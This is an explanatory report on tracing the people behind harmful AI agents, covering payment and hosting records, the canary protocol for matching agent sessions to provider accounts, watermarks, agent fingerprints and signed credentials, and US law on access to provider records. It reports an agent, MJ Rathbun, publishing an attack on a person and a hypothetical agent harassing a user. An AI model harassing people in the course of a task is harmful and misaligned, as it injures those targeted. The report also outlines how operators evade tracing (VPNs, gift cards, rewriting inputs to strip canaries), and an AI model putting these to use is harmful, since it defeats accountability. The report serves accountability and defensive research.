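The issuing bank holds the verified name. US banks must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number when a customer opens an account, and must take steps to verify the customer's identity. They do not send this information to the merchant, which here is the model provider. A merchant can ask the bank to compare the street number and postcode the customer entered with those on file, but this common check does not cover the name. Paul could therefore type "John Smith" beside his own card number, and the payment might well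 go through, which would leave the model provider with a false name.

For many online card payments in Europe, the bank must check that the customer is present, often by asking for approval in its mobile app. The bank may then have a record that somebody with access to the customer's phone approved that particular charge. Such a record makes a stolen card number a less likely explanation, though a relative or colleague could have used the phone.

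Investigators trace the payment through the same companies in turn. The model provider supplies its token or customer number, the processor uses it to find the card, and the issuing bank finds the cardholder. Processors such as Stripe mainly check the identity of the businesses that receive money, because those are their customers, and know much less about the people who pay. These checks help with obscure resellers, because a reseller that takes cards through a processor must have identified itself to that processor, even if its website gives no address.

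Some model providers and most social platforms offer free accounts, so there may also be no payment to trace. Let's Encrypt, which issues the free certificates that websites use for encrypted connections, is an extreme case. According to its *Law Enforcement Request Guidelines*, it collects no legal identity or payment information because it charges nothing.

### Prepaid cards, cryptocurrency and agents that pay

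Prepaid card payments go through the same network, but the issuer may not have a verified name for the cardholder. US banks generally identify the holder of a reloadable prepaid card, but not the buyer of a gift card that can't be reloaded. The issuer can still find out which shop activated the card and when, which might lead to camera footage or to the card or account used to buy it. European Union rules are stricter and allow anonymous prepaid cards only for small sums, with a limit of 50 euros for an online payment. Merchants can also refuse prepaid cards, which they can usually recognize from the first digits of the card number.

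Anyone can see most cryptocurrency transfers on a public ledger, but the ledger lists wallet addresses, not people. Suppose Paul buys a stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold the value of a dollar, on an exchange and sends it to his cloud host. The host's records link the payment to his account, and the ledger shows that the money came from the exchange. Exchanges in the United States and the European Union generally have to identify their customers. If this one has done so, it can identify Paul as the payer, as the issuing bank could for a card payment.

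The trail is weaker if Paul got the coins from a private seller or passed them through a service that mixes many people's money. DigitalOcean's *Legal* page lists a "Stablecoin Payment Addendum", which suggests that mainstream hosts, not just obscure ones, now accept stablecoins. Customers who pay this way are not necessarily anonymous, because the host may ask for other details and the wallet may belong to an identified person.

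Agents that can pay for things add a second payment trail. The operator pays for the agent by card, and the agent may then pay other companies for data, computing power or goods. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced systems that give an agent a token to use in place of the user's card, often with limits on what the agent may buy. The seller sees the token, but it is still linked to an ordinary bank customer, so investigators can trace it to a verified name in much the same way as any other card payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, adds signed instructions that show what the user authorised. These could help show whether the operator approved a purchase or the agent went beyond its instructions.

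The other main approach uses stablecoins. With x402, a system that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in 2025, a website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent resends the request with a signed payment from its wallet. The seller does not have to open an account for the buyer. If a company manages the wallet, that company may know who the customer is. If the operator generated the wallet himself, the seller has an address, a time and whatever its server logged about the connection.

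This could matter for model calls as well as purchases, because a seller that took x402 payments for individual calls would have no registered account to connect them to, only a wallet.

### What remains when the model is self-hosted

If Paul runs the model himself, only the model provider's records are missing. His agent still posts through the six social accounts from some network address, and he needed at least one email address to open them. A site that distributes models may also have logged his download, and some models require users to sign in first. Thousands of people may have downloaded the same file, so a download record is weak evidence unless something else points to Paul.

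The records available depend heavily on where the operator runs the model. Capable models need expensive processors, which many operators rent by the hour. The cloud host then has records of the payment and the rental, and may also have the disk that holds the agent's instructions and history. The host does not log the model calls, but the operator's own software may have saved them to that disk.

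If Paul runs the agent on a computer at home, other companies have much less information about it. The internet provider's records show which household had the connection, and the social platform's records show when the accounts were active. The only record of what he told the agent is on his own computer, if he kept it. Investigators would have to identify him before they could examine the computer.

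### The records behind MJ Rathbun

The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun described its setup in enough detail to show how these records might have been linked. In the statement that The Shamblog reproduces, the operator says they told the agent to use GitHub's command-line tool, which lets a program use GitHub through typed commands, and to create a blog with Quarto, a free publishing program. The agent ran in a virtual machine with its own accounts and used models from several providers.

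The table assumes that the operator's description is true, that the GitHub account was free, that GitHub also hosted the blog, that the operator used no VPN, and that the operator paid at least one commercial model provider or reseller with a personal bank card. The description does not establish whether the virtual machine was on a home computer or a rented server, so the table includes both.

| Company | What it probably held | Name, or pointer to another company |
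|---|---|---|
| GitHub | An email address and the network addresses used to register and work; a name only if someone typed one in | Pointer to the email service, and to the internet provider or cloud host |
| Email service | Login addresses, perhaps a recovery phone number | Pointer to the internet provider or phone company |
| Internet provider, if the machine was at home | The subscriber's name, the address of the connection and payment details | Name of the person who has the contract |
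| Cloud host, if the machine was rented | A typed name, a card token, the rental record and perhaps the disk | Unchecked name; pointer to the payment processor, and through API keys to the model providers |
| Model provider with the operator as a direct customer | A typed name, an email address, a card token and perhaps the calls | Unchecked name; pointer to the payment processor |
| Reseller, if the operator used one | Account details, credit purchases and data about each request | Perhaps an unchecked name; pointer to the payment processor |
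| Model provider behind a reseller | Perhaps the text of the calls, with a hash | Pointer to the reseller |
| Payment processor | The card number and the name typed with it | Pointer to the issuing bank |
| Issuing bank | The cardholder's identity details | Verified name |

OpenClaw is missing from the table because its developers had no need to keep an account for each user.

If the machine was at home, the most direct way to find a name involved only two companies. GitHub could have supplied the network address the agent used when it published the attack, and the internet provider could have matched that address to a subscriber. The virtual machine would have made little difference, because in an ordinary setup its traffic still leaves through the household's connection. The subscriber's name is often reliable because the provider serves a real address and somebody pays the bill. But the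 subscriber may be the operator's parent or flatmate, and the provider may not have checked the name against an identity document.

To get a name that a bank had verified, an investigator would have needed records from at least three companies: the model provider that handled the attack post, its payment processor and the issuing bank. This route starts from the text of the post, so the investigator would first have had to find the right model provider and match the post to its logs. A reseller would have added a fourth company. A route from GitHub through a rented server would also have involved four companies: GitHub, the cloud host, the payment processor and the bank.

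A VPN would have blocked the route through the internet provider, or at least added a company that might keep no logs, but it would not have hidden the card. Paying with a gift card would have removed the bank's verified name but left the home IP address in GitHub's logs. To block both routes, the operator would have had to be careful with both the network connection and the payments from the day the accounts were opened.

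## Matching observed behaviour to an account

A model provider files its records by account, and Dana does not know which account the agent was using. Someone has to match the messages she received to one session among all those the provider was running.

Even complete logs may not be enough to match a post to an account. Paul's log shows a customer asking for short replies to social media posts, and thousands of other customers may have asked for something similar in the same hour. The log doesn't record the posting itself, and his software may shorten or translate the text before posting it. A provider that stores text by account number may also have no index of the words, so finding one sentence would mean searching all the text from that period.

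### Matching on identifiers, times and text

The easiest match uses an identifier that appears in both sets of records, as when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials in July. An API key on the disk of Paul's rented server would work, as would a request number. Many providers attach a request number to each call, and a badly built agent might publish it in an error message. A lookup like this usually returns one account or none. But harassment victims rarely see such an identifier, because an agent can post a message without revealing one.

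Dana knows the time of every message, and a model call must have come before each one. Suppose one account in a hundred makes a call in any given minute. Checking the minute before one message leaves 1% of accounts. Checking five such minutes would leave one in ten billion if accounts made their calls at random, but a reseller or a large company makes calls every minute of the day and passes every check. Timing therefore rules out most small customers and leaves a group of busy ones, with Paul's account among them. The method fails altogether if the agent writes its messages in batches and posts them hours later.

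Matching text can narrow the search much faster. The provider can search its logged replies for a sentence from one of the messages, much as US investigators have used a warrant to search for particular ChatGPT prompts. A long sentence is nearly unique, and Paul's agent sends forty messages a day to choose from. The search fails if his software changed the wording, and a short message like "nobody likes you" could appear in many unrelated sessions.

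The provider can also search the model's inputs. Paul's agent reads Dana's posts, so its prompts contain her words. Chocron and colleagues count any sufficiently long stretch of an agent's input as a usable signal if it is unique within the period searched. But other people's software also reads public posts. If one of Dana's friends has a chatbot summarise her feed, the friend's session will contain the same text.

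### The canary protocol

Chocron and colleagues propose giving the agent something chosen to help match it to an account, instead of relying on whatever it happened to read. Their four-step protocol needs an authority to act for the victim, such as the police, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company. The provider must be able to authenticate the authority's requests, and it keeps a record of them for later audit.

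1. Inject. The authority works out what the agent reads and draws up a list of signals that would look ordinary there. It picks some at random, keeps the choice secret and places them where the agent will read them.
2. Request. The authority notes when the agent read the signals. It sends each provider that might be involved the chosen signals, a short time window around that moment and the minimum number of signals that should count as a match.
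3. Search. The provider checks every session active in the window and counts how many of the signals went into the model.
4. Return. The provider produces a ranked list of the sessions that reached the minimum. It can warn, slow down or suspend the account itself, or pass the result to the authority for investigation or legal process.

The provider runs the search itself, so the authority does not see the text of unrelated sessions. The time window keeps the search manageable because the provider has to check only the sessions active then, not its whole log.

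Paul's agent would be easy to reach, since it reads whatever Dana posts. An agent that answers messages or phone calls is even easier, because the authority can contact it directly. Agents that choose their own targets are harder to reach. The authority has to guess where such an agent will go next, for instance by noticing that it is working through a company's staff list, and plant signals there in advance. A wrong guess produces no match, but it doesn't incriminate anyone.

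MJ Rathbun might have been a good candidate. It replied to people on GitHub and kept running for six days after the attack, so GitHub's staff could have put a code in a comment and waited for the agent to read it. But its operator was switching between models from several providers, and only the provider that processed the comment would have had the code in its log.

### Lexical and semantic canaries

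A lexical canary is a distinctive string of text that the provider finds by exact matching. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a reference code, RMA-7T4Q19, in a message to a support agent. Six random letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion combinations, so the code is very unlikely to appear in an unrelated session by chance. Another reader of the same page could still pick it up, so it is better to put the code where only the suspected agent will look.

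Exact strings can easily be lost or altered, even when nobody is trying to remove them. A voice agent may mishear a code, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before sending it to the model. Long-running agents often replace their older messages with a summary to save space.

A semantic canary is a property of the content that survives such changes, for example its meaning, style or structure. A caller might sound angry and keep returning to a missed delivery, or a web page might have the layout of a library catalogue. The provider searches for these properties with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise each one, because a text match cannot find them. The classifier works on either the text or the large model's internal activations.

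Plenty of callers are angry, so one property identifies nobody. The authority therefore plants several and looks for the combination. It starts with a list of n possible properties and draws a secret set K containing k of them. If F is the set of properties that the classifier finds in a session, the session matches when at least m of the planted ones are present:

|F ∩ K| ≥ m

Planting five properties from a list of 30 gives 142,506 possible sets. Setting m below k allows for a signal or two being lost in transit. A higher m produces fewer false matches but misses more of the sessions that did contain the signals.

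### What the tests found

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. For conversations, they had a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, write 200,000 twelve-turn exchanges on everyday topics, then had a model rewrite some of the user's turns to add the signals. For web agents, they altered pages from a sample of 10,000 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For hacking, they built an agent on another small Qwen model and had it attack fifteen practice websites, each hiding a text "flag" that the agent had to find.

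In the conversation and hacking tests, exact search recovered every planted code. On web pages, recovery depended on whether the code reached the model. Each reported visible code got through more than 60% of the time, even when a language model extracted the page's content first.

The results for semantic canaries, with five planted each time, were as follows.

| Setting | Signals required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Unmarked sessions tested |
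|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | about 200,000 |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Hacking sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

Stricter settings reduce false matches but miss more of the marked pages and conversations. Requiring all five signals on web pages cut false matches to 2.0% but also lowered the share of marked pages found to 86.3%. For conversations, planting nine signals and requiring six gave a false-match rate of 0.20% and found 79.0% of the marked conversations.

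The conversation figures are based on the most data, but the data are synthetic. Real people may write less predictably than a small model, which could make planted traits harder to pick out. The hacking figures are rough because there were only 28 marked sessions at five signals, so one more miss would have lowered the detection rate by more than three points. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones. Chocron and colleagues ran no comparison at equal length, so they cannot rule out that the detector did better partly because of the extra length.

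Paul might also rewrite what his agent reads to destroy any signals in it. In the tests, this weakened matching by an amount that varied a lot between settings, and it tended to remove information the agent needed for its task. Exact codes offer little protection against an operator who does this, so Chocron and colleagues recommend them only for operators who are not hiding.

Other limits come from the design. The provider must cooperate and must have kept the text, or whatever the classifier needs, until the search. The agent must still be active, because it has to read the signal after somebody has complained. If Paul had stopped before Dana reported him, the authority would have to fall back on searching for his old messages. The method can't trace agents that run on self-hosted models. No provider took part in the tests, and the largest search that Chocron and colleagues timed covered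 13,000 documents. Search time rose in proportion to the number of documents, so searching a bigger log for exact codes should be feasible, but nobody has shown that the whole procedure works on a provider's live traffic.

### False matches in a large log

Even a false-match rate of 1.5% produces many wrong matches when a provider tests many sessions. If 100,000 sessions were active in the window and one of them was Paul's, the conversation test would wrongly match about 1,500 others. Paul's session would probably be on the list too, but a match picked at random would have less than a one in 1,500 chance of being his.

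The stricter setting, with its 0.2% rate, wrongly matches about 200 sessions and has a 79% chance of matching Paul's. A match picked at random would be his about once in 250 times. The matches give an abuse team a useful shortlist, but it would be reckless to suspend an account, let alone name a person, based on one of them.

One way to reduce false matches is to plant new signals and search again. If the errors in the two searches are independent, the probability that a wrong account matches both times is the product of the two false-match rates.

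| Searches | Chance of finding the right account every time | Expected wrong matches among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One at 1.5% | 96.4% | 1,500 |
| One at 0.2% | 79% | 200 |
| Two at 0.2% | 62% | 0.4 |
| Three at 1.5% | 90% | 0.3 |

Two strict searches cut the expected number of wrong matches from 200 to 0.4, but they would miss Paul 38% of the time. Over many such cases, only about three in five of the accounts that matched twice would be the right ones, so a double match is not conclusive. On these figures, three looser searches do better than two strict ones and need fifteen planted signals instead of eighteen.

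All of this assumes independence, which may well not hold. An innocent session matches because it happens to have the right mix of properties, and whatever caused that mix may still be present an hour later. For example, an airline's support agent will keep receiving angry messages about delays all day. Drawing a new set of signals helps, but less so if some sessions have many of the properties on the list. Chocron and colleagues also point out that how often several properties occur together can't be worked out from how common each one is.

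Large customers can falsely match both searches even when every error is independent. Paul's agent may start a new session between two searches, so the provider has to look for accounts, rather than sessions, that match both times. At the 0.2% rate, a company with 1,000 sessions in each window would have about an 86% chance of at least one false match per search, so it would turn up in both about three times in four.

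Repeated searches can also miss the same account. If Paul's software reduces Dana's posts to a few words before sending them to the model, a second search will probably miss him for the same reason as the first.

The provider can shorten the list better by combining the methods. It can check whether the replies from each matching session contain one of Dana's messages, and whether the calls came just before the messages appeared. An innocent session is very unlikely to pass both tests as well as the canary search. The drawback is that a program or a member of staff has to go through the text of perhaps 200 customers who have nothing to do with the case.

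### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's output. In the most common method, before the model generates each word or word fragment, the software uses a secret rule to split the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and makes the model more likely to choose from the green list. Ordinary writing contains a predictable share of green words, so a detector that knows the rule can recognise a text with too many.

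If Dana's messages had a watermark, she could use it to identify which company's model wrote them, and so whom to ask for records. But a standard watermark is the same for every customer. Researchers have designed watermarks that carry a user number, which would in principle identify the account, but encoding the number takes a fair amount of text and Dana's messages are short. Rewording a message also weakens its watermark.

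Model fingerprinting has the same limit, whether investigators recognise the model by its answers to carefully chosen questions or by a signal its developer trained into it. Chocron and colleagues argue that both techniques work in the wrong direction because they start from the model's output. Only the provider's records connect a session to an account, so investigators need a signal that reaches those records.

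A website can also fingerprint the agent's software. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test site and recorded how visitors connected to it, when they sent requests, and how they clicked, typed and moved the mouse. A classifier combining these features distinguished six kinds of agent from one another, from human visitors and from older web crawlers with 100% accuracy. The Claude and Gemini agents set up their connections almost identically but handled the mouse and keyboard differently.

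"Whose agent" in that title means which product. Three of the six were open-source frameworks that Kang and colleagues ran on the same OpenAI model, so the classifier was recognising the framework, not the model. Anyone can download such a framework and connect it to a model of their choice. An investigator who matches the fingerprint to a company's own agent knows where to send a request, but a match to an open-source framework may not reveal even that. In either case, two customers running the same software would look alike.

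### What a signed request proves

All of these methods work without the agent's cooperation. Agents could instead identify themselves, and the scheme with the most industry support is Web Bot Auth, a way of signing web requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft, dated 1 September. Meunier works at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and Major at Google.

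The agent's provider creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. IP addresses and browser names can also suggest which agent is visiting, but anyone can fake a browser name, and many customers of a cloud host may share a block of IP addresses.

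A valid signature ties the request to a web address and little else. Meunier and Major write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". Signers make their own keys, so nobody vets the signer first. An operator can also abandon one web address and start again at another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the scheme for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. They also caution against tying a key to an individual, because others could use the key to track that person.

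The signature does not even prove that an AI model is involved, because an ordinary scripted program can also use an authenticated agent identity. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a paper on verifying agents, compares this to a bot logging in with a person's valid password.

In tracing, a signature mainly identifies the company that provides the agent. If ChatGPT Agent damages a website, the signature on its requests shows that OpenAI is the company to ask, and OpenAI could then look for sessions that visited the site at that time. A provider that gave each customer a separate key could go straight from the signature to the account, though the customer's name would still be in the provider's files and not in the signature.

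The working group has not settled how much an agent should reveal. Its July agenda set aside forty minutes for signed requests and another forty for a proposal on anonymous bot authentication (IETF, 2026).

### Credentials that lead to a person

A credential from an outside issuer can bind an agent to more than a web address. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes what a bank would want from one: which agent is acting, for whom, and with what authority. The issuer checks these facts and signs a statement of them, and the agent presents the statement to whoever asks. A common format for such statements exists, but companies that sell agent platforms increasingly issue identifiers in formats of their own. In the United States, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology began a project on the identity and authorisation of AI agents in 2026,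 according to Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*

An agent's credential may not name anybody. The sample credential in *AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for a decentralised scheme, records an agent's scores on tests of planning and tool use. That might reassure a customer, but it would not help Dana. *How to Count AIs* (2026) comes closer by proposing a registry that would link an agent's signed credentials to a legal entity, much as certificates now link websites to domain names. The infrastructure for it does not exist yet.

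Matching is also harder when an operator runs many copies of one agent. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards, concludes that nobody can enforce one identity per copy without tying each identity to particular hardware. This is more of a problem for working out which copy did the damage than for finding the operator.

China has gone furthest towards a credential meant for tracing. In June 2026 it released seven national standards on how agents identify themselves and work together, according to *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026). The identity system gives agents what *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) calls digital ID cards. A related national service, due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, would connect agents to verified people. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe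 its design in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They wrote before the launch, so they do not cover how it performs, and several of them work for the bodies building it.

The service splits the link between agent and person across two government agencies. The Ministry of Public Security checks the person's identity, partly by face scan, and gives the State Information Center a reference number in place of the name. The State Information Center links that number to the agent's key and issues a credential showing that the agent belongs to a verified person. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents proof of the credential, and that service keeps a record.

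To trace an agent, a legal authority starts with the service's record, which identifies the agent. The authority orders the State Information Center to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to match that number to a name. Neither agency can make the link alone, but a state that can compel both can always make it. The model provider is not involved, so the method would work even for a self-hosted model.

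The design has gaps that He and colleagues acknowledge. Sub-agents that share their parent's connection also share its key, so a trace cannot show which of them acted. The verified person may be a front for somebody else. Registration is also voluntary, because current law does not require an operator to link an agent to anyone.

### Why a wrongdoer may carry no identifier

The main weakness of nearly all these schemes is that registration is voluntary. Paul has no reason to sign his agent's requests or register the agent under his name. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of browsing agents, judges systems such as Web Bot Auth ineffective because some agents don't identify themselves.

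Most web requests have no signature, and Meunier and Major stress that a website's operator cannot infer anything from its absence, not even whether the visitor is a machine. Paul's agent can log in to its six social accounts as a person would.

Websites could push operators to register by turning away agents without credentials. He and colleagues expect this to be the main reason people register, and it could work for services that only agents use. A social platform has a harder choice, because demanding credentials from everyone would shut out human users who have none, while demanding them only from agents would give Paul another reason to pass his agent off as a human. Paul could also steal a credential or pay somebody to register for him, and the trace would then lead to the wrong person.

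Identifiers are more promising for operators who mean no harm. A company might sign its retention agent's requests just so that websites let the agent in. If the agent drifted into harassing customers, a recipient or platform could use the signature to reach the company within minutes, without a canary or a search of anyone's logs.

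## Government access to provider records under US law

Once someone has matched an agent's behaviour to an account, the police still need the account's records, and a US provider will usually require a legal order before handing them over. Two bodies of law determine what kind of order they need. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and generally requires a warrant for a search in a criminal investigation. A judge may grant a warrant only if the police show probable cause and describe the search specifically enough to limit what officers can look through. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 adds rules for companies that carry, store or process other people's data. The latest major Fourth Amendment ruling in this area is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which concerned phone locations but may matter for prompts too.

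### From bank records to phone locations

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, so the police can get it without a warrant. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cancelled cheques and deposit slips that the government had obtained from his bank. He had given the information to the bank, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and had taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialled on his landline.

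In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to extend its earlier rulings on third-party records to phone location records. Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack stores had obtained, without a warrant, records showing which cell sites a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that obtaining a week of these records was a search, because they reveal far more about a person than cheques or dialled numbers do. It also reasoned that phone users do not share the records in any ordinary sense, since a phone generates them automatically and few people can manage without one.

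*Chatrie* began with a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019. The police had no suspect, but witnesses and camera footage suggested that the robber had been talking on a phone. The police obtained a warrant that required Google to search its Location History database, which logged the positions of users' phones about every two minutes. Google first produced anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. It then gave the police two hours of movements for nine of those users, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

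On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the police had conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data. Justice Kagan wrote for a majority of five, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little for the Fourth Amendment to apply. Kagan replied that it applies however much or little information the police obtain. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. Kagan answered that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to some company's service, and that they do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

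The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It left the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to decide whether each of the warrant's three steps had probable cause and enough particularity. It also left open whether the good-faith exception applies, which lets prosecutors use evidence from a defective warrant if the officers reasonably relied on it. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the exception will almost certainly apply to Chatrie. For now, police can still identify a suspect through a warrant later found invalid, and prosecutors can still use that evidence to win a conviction if the exception applies.

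### How far *Chatrie* reaches into an account

The holding covers only the location of mobile phones. Justice Alito doubted in his dissent that this limit would last. He asked whether police would now need a warrant for records of someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, which he thought could be just as revealing. He accepted that these records still fall under the third-party doctrine, but warned that the warrant requirement might soon extend to "all forms of digital surveillance".

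The NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, advises its members that *Chatrie* opens new possibilities for challenging demands for banking and messaging records. The law firm WilmerHale, which filed a brief in the case supporting neither side, is more cautious. Its note *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* concludes that *Miller* and *Smith* remain good law but cover less and less, and that courts will more readily protect material that users treat as their own.

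By that test, the records that name an operator have the weakest protection. Paul, the invented harasser, gave his model provider a name and a card number for billing, much as Miller gave his bank a deposit slip. It is less clear whether police need a warrant for the IP addresses recorded at login. After *Carpenter*, federal appeals courts generally allowed police to obtain IP addresses without one, as the First Circuit did for a messaging app's user in *United States v. Hood* (2019). But a long list of addresses can roughly show where someone has been, and *Chatrie* ruled out the argument that a short period of location data doesn't count. Defendants will probably argue that logins from a phone now need a warrant, though that argument is much weaker for an agent that always connects from the same rented server.

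Prompts have the best claim to protection. Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when a company stores them. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) argues that a chat log fits this description even better. Because *Chatrie* is about location, Suarez and Mieczkowski warn lawyers not to rely on it alone. They would combine it with *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which the Sixth Circuit held that the government needs a warrant to make a provider disclose the content of a customer's emails.

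No court seems to have settled whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), published in May, found no federal ruling on the question. In June, Suarez and Mieczkowski report, a Manhattan judge declined to block a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man charged with securities fraud. The defendant had argued that the search would expose privileged material about his defence, and the judge left him free to raise that point later. Because the government already had a warrant, the case did not test whether it needed one.

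One earlier ruling favours the government. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified chat logs in *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against it. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, he reasoned that users had a weaker privacy interest in these logs than people have in wiretapped calls, because they had voluntarily given the text to a platform. The ruling concerned evidence in a civil case and came five months before *Chatrie*, but a prosecutor could use the same reasoning.

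An agent's log is a less sympathetic case for privacy protection than a person's chat. Paul's agent may make hundreds of calls that no human reads, and few people would call the log a diary. But those calls contain his instructions in his own words, and the replies follow from them. A court could reasonably protect the whole log to avoid sorting the personal parts from the mechanical ones.

Gorsuch's approach might also help Paul. Gorsuch would ask whether the data was Chatrie's property, and he relied partly on Google's terms, which described the data as the user's information and let users edit, export or delete it. An API contract that gives the customer ownership of prompts and replies would support a similar property claim.

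The number of companies with access to the data could weaken Paul's claim to privacy. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's report of a 2026 conference panel, records the panellists' view that chat logs deserve protection. But they cautioned that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy when someone uses layered agentic tools or third-party plug-ins, because so many companies may have access to the data. One example of such a setup is an agent that reaches its model through a reseller and sends the results to several other services.

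### The ladder in the Stored Communications Act

*A User's Guide to the Stored Communications Act* (Kerr, 2004) describes the Act as the federal statute that governs the privacy of stored internet communications. The Act has three levels of protection, which increase with the sensitivity of the record. According to an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual, the drafters thought people had a greater privacy interest in the content of their stored emails than in information about their accounts. Section numbers below refer to Title 18 of the US Code.

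| What the government wants | What it needs | What it must show | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic subscriber records: name; address; telephone connection records or session times and durations; start date and types of service; telephone number or other subscriber identifier, including a temporarily assigned network address; means of payment, including any card or bank account number | A subpoena | That the records are relevant to an investigation; no judge has to approve the demand first | § 2703(c)(2) |
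| Other non-content records, such as the addresses an account sent email to or detailed usage logs | A court order | Specific facts that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | § 2703(c)(1)(B) and (d) |
| Content, such as emails, files, prompts and replies | A warrant | Probable cause | § 2703(a) and (b)(1)(A) |

Legal process that meets a higher standard can also obtain records available under a lower one, so police with a warrant for Paul's prompts do not need a separate subpoena for his name. The government does not have to notify the customer when it obtains non-content records, and under § 2705(b) a court can forbid the provider to tell the customer. Investigators can require the provider to preserve the records it already has while they prepare their paperwork.

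Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains that § 2702 generally prohibits the companies it covers from voluntarily disclosing the content of communications. The section also restricts what they can tell the government about a customer's account. Under the main exception for police, which covers emergencies, a provider may hand over records at once if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

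A subpoena is the lowest level of legal process and the most useful for tracing an operator. A prosecutor can use one to get a name, a card number and login IP addresses without going to a judge, and these are often enough to find someone. But a subpoena for subscriber records has to specify a subscriber, so an investigator who has only the text of a harmful message cannot use one until something connects the text to an account.

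The Stored Communications Act clearly requires a warrant only for content that a communications provider has stored for 180 days or less. For older content, the government can use a subpoena or a court order if it notifies the customer, and similar rules apply to material held by a remote computing service. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, add that under some interpretations, the government also doesn't need a warrant for content the user has already opened. They propose replacing these exceptions with a single warrant rule. Both are former federal prosecutors, and Salgado managed Google's dealings with law enforcement for 13 years.

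In practice, *Warshak* has closed much of the gap. The Sixth Circuit held that the Act is unconstitutional to the extent that it allows the government to obtain email content without a warrant, and many technology companies now insist on a warrant for content of any age. Pfefferkorn reports in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that OpenAI's US company discloses user content to law enforcement only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. The policy of xAI, which makes the Grok models, is less clear. It refers to "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

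### Whether the Act covers model providers

The ladder applies to only two kinds of company, which Congress defined in 1986. The court in *Hately v. Watts*, a lawsuit over access to a man's email, quotes both definitions. An electronic communication service lets its users send or receive electronic communications. A remote computing service provides computer storage or processing to the public. An email company clearly fits the first definition and a cloud host clearly fits the second, but Congress wrote both without chatbots in mind.

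Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, argues that model providers qualify. She points out that courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication for more than 20 years, even though one end is a machine. Courts have also counted search terms and entries in web forms as content. By that reasoning, both a prompt and the model's reply are content.

She builds on Pell and Salgado, who argue from the Act's legislative history that a communication does not need a second person. In their view, a prompt to an AI service is content even if the user is the only person involved, and a company that processes prompts is at least a remote computing service. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) lists OpenAI among the providers the 1986 legislation governs.

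Federal investigators also seem to think the Stored Communications Act covers OpenAI. When Homeland Security agents applied for a warrant to the company in 2025, they cited § 2703(a), (b) and (c), which would apply only if the Act covered it. Pfefferkorn concedes that this is thin evidence, since the agents may have copied the citations from a template for email warrants. The panellists in Perkins Coie's report also thought that many chatbots fall under the Act, but accepted that a court might disagree because the Act's definitions are dated and technical.

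An agent's API traffic probably fits the Act's definitions at least as well as a person's chat. An electronic communication includes any electronic transfer of data, whether or not a human writes or reads it. The user is the person or organisation with the account, not the program that makes the calls. An API call is much like what companies did in the 1980s when they sent payroll and hospital records to distant computers for processing.

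The Act's rules on remote computing services may protect API customers better than consumers. They cover only content that the company holds solely to store or process it for the customer and is not allowed to access for other purposes. Consumers' chats may fail this test if the provider can train its models on them. Large providers generally do not train on API data unless the customer agrees, so an API log is more likely to pass. However, the provider may still read some of the log to detect abuse, and a prosecutor could argue that this is another purpose.

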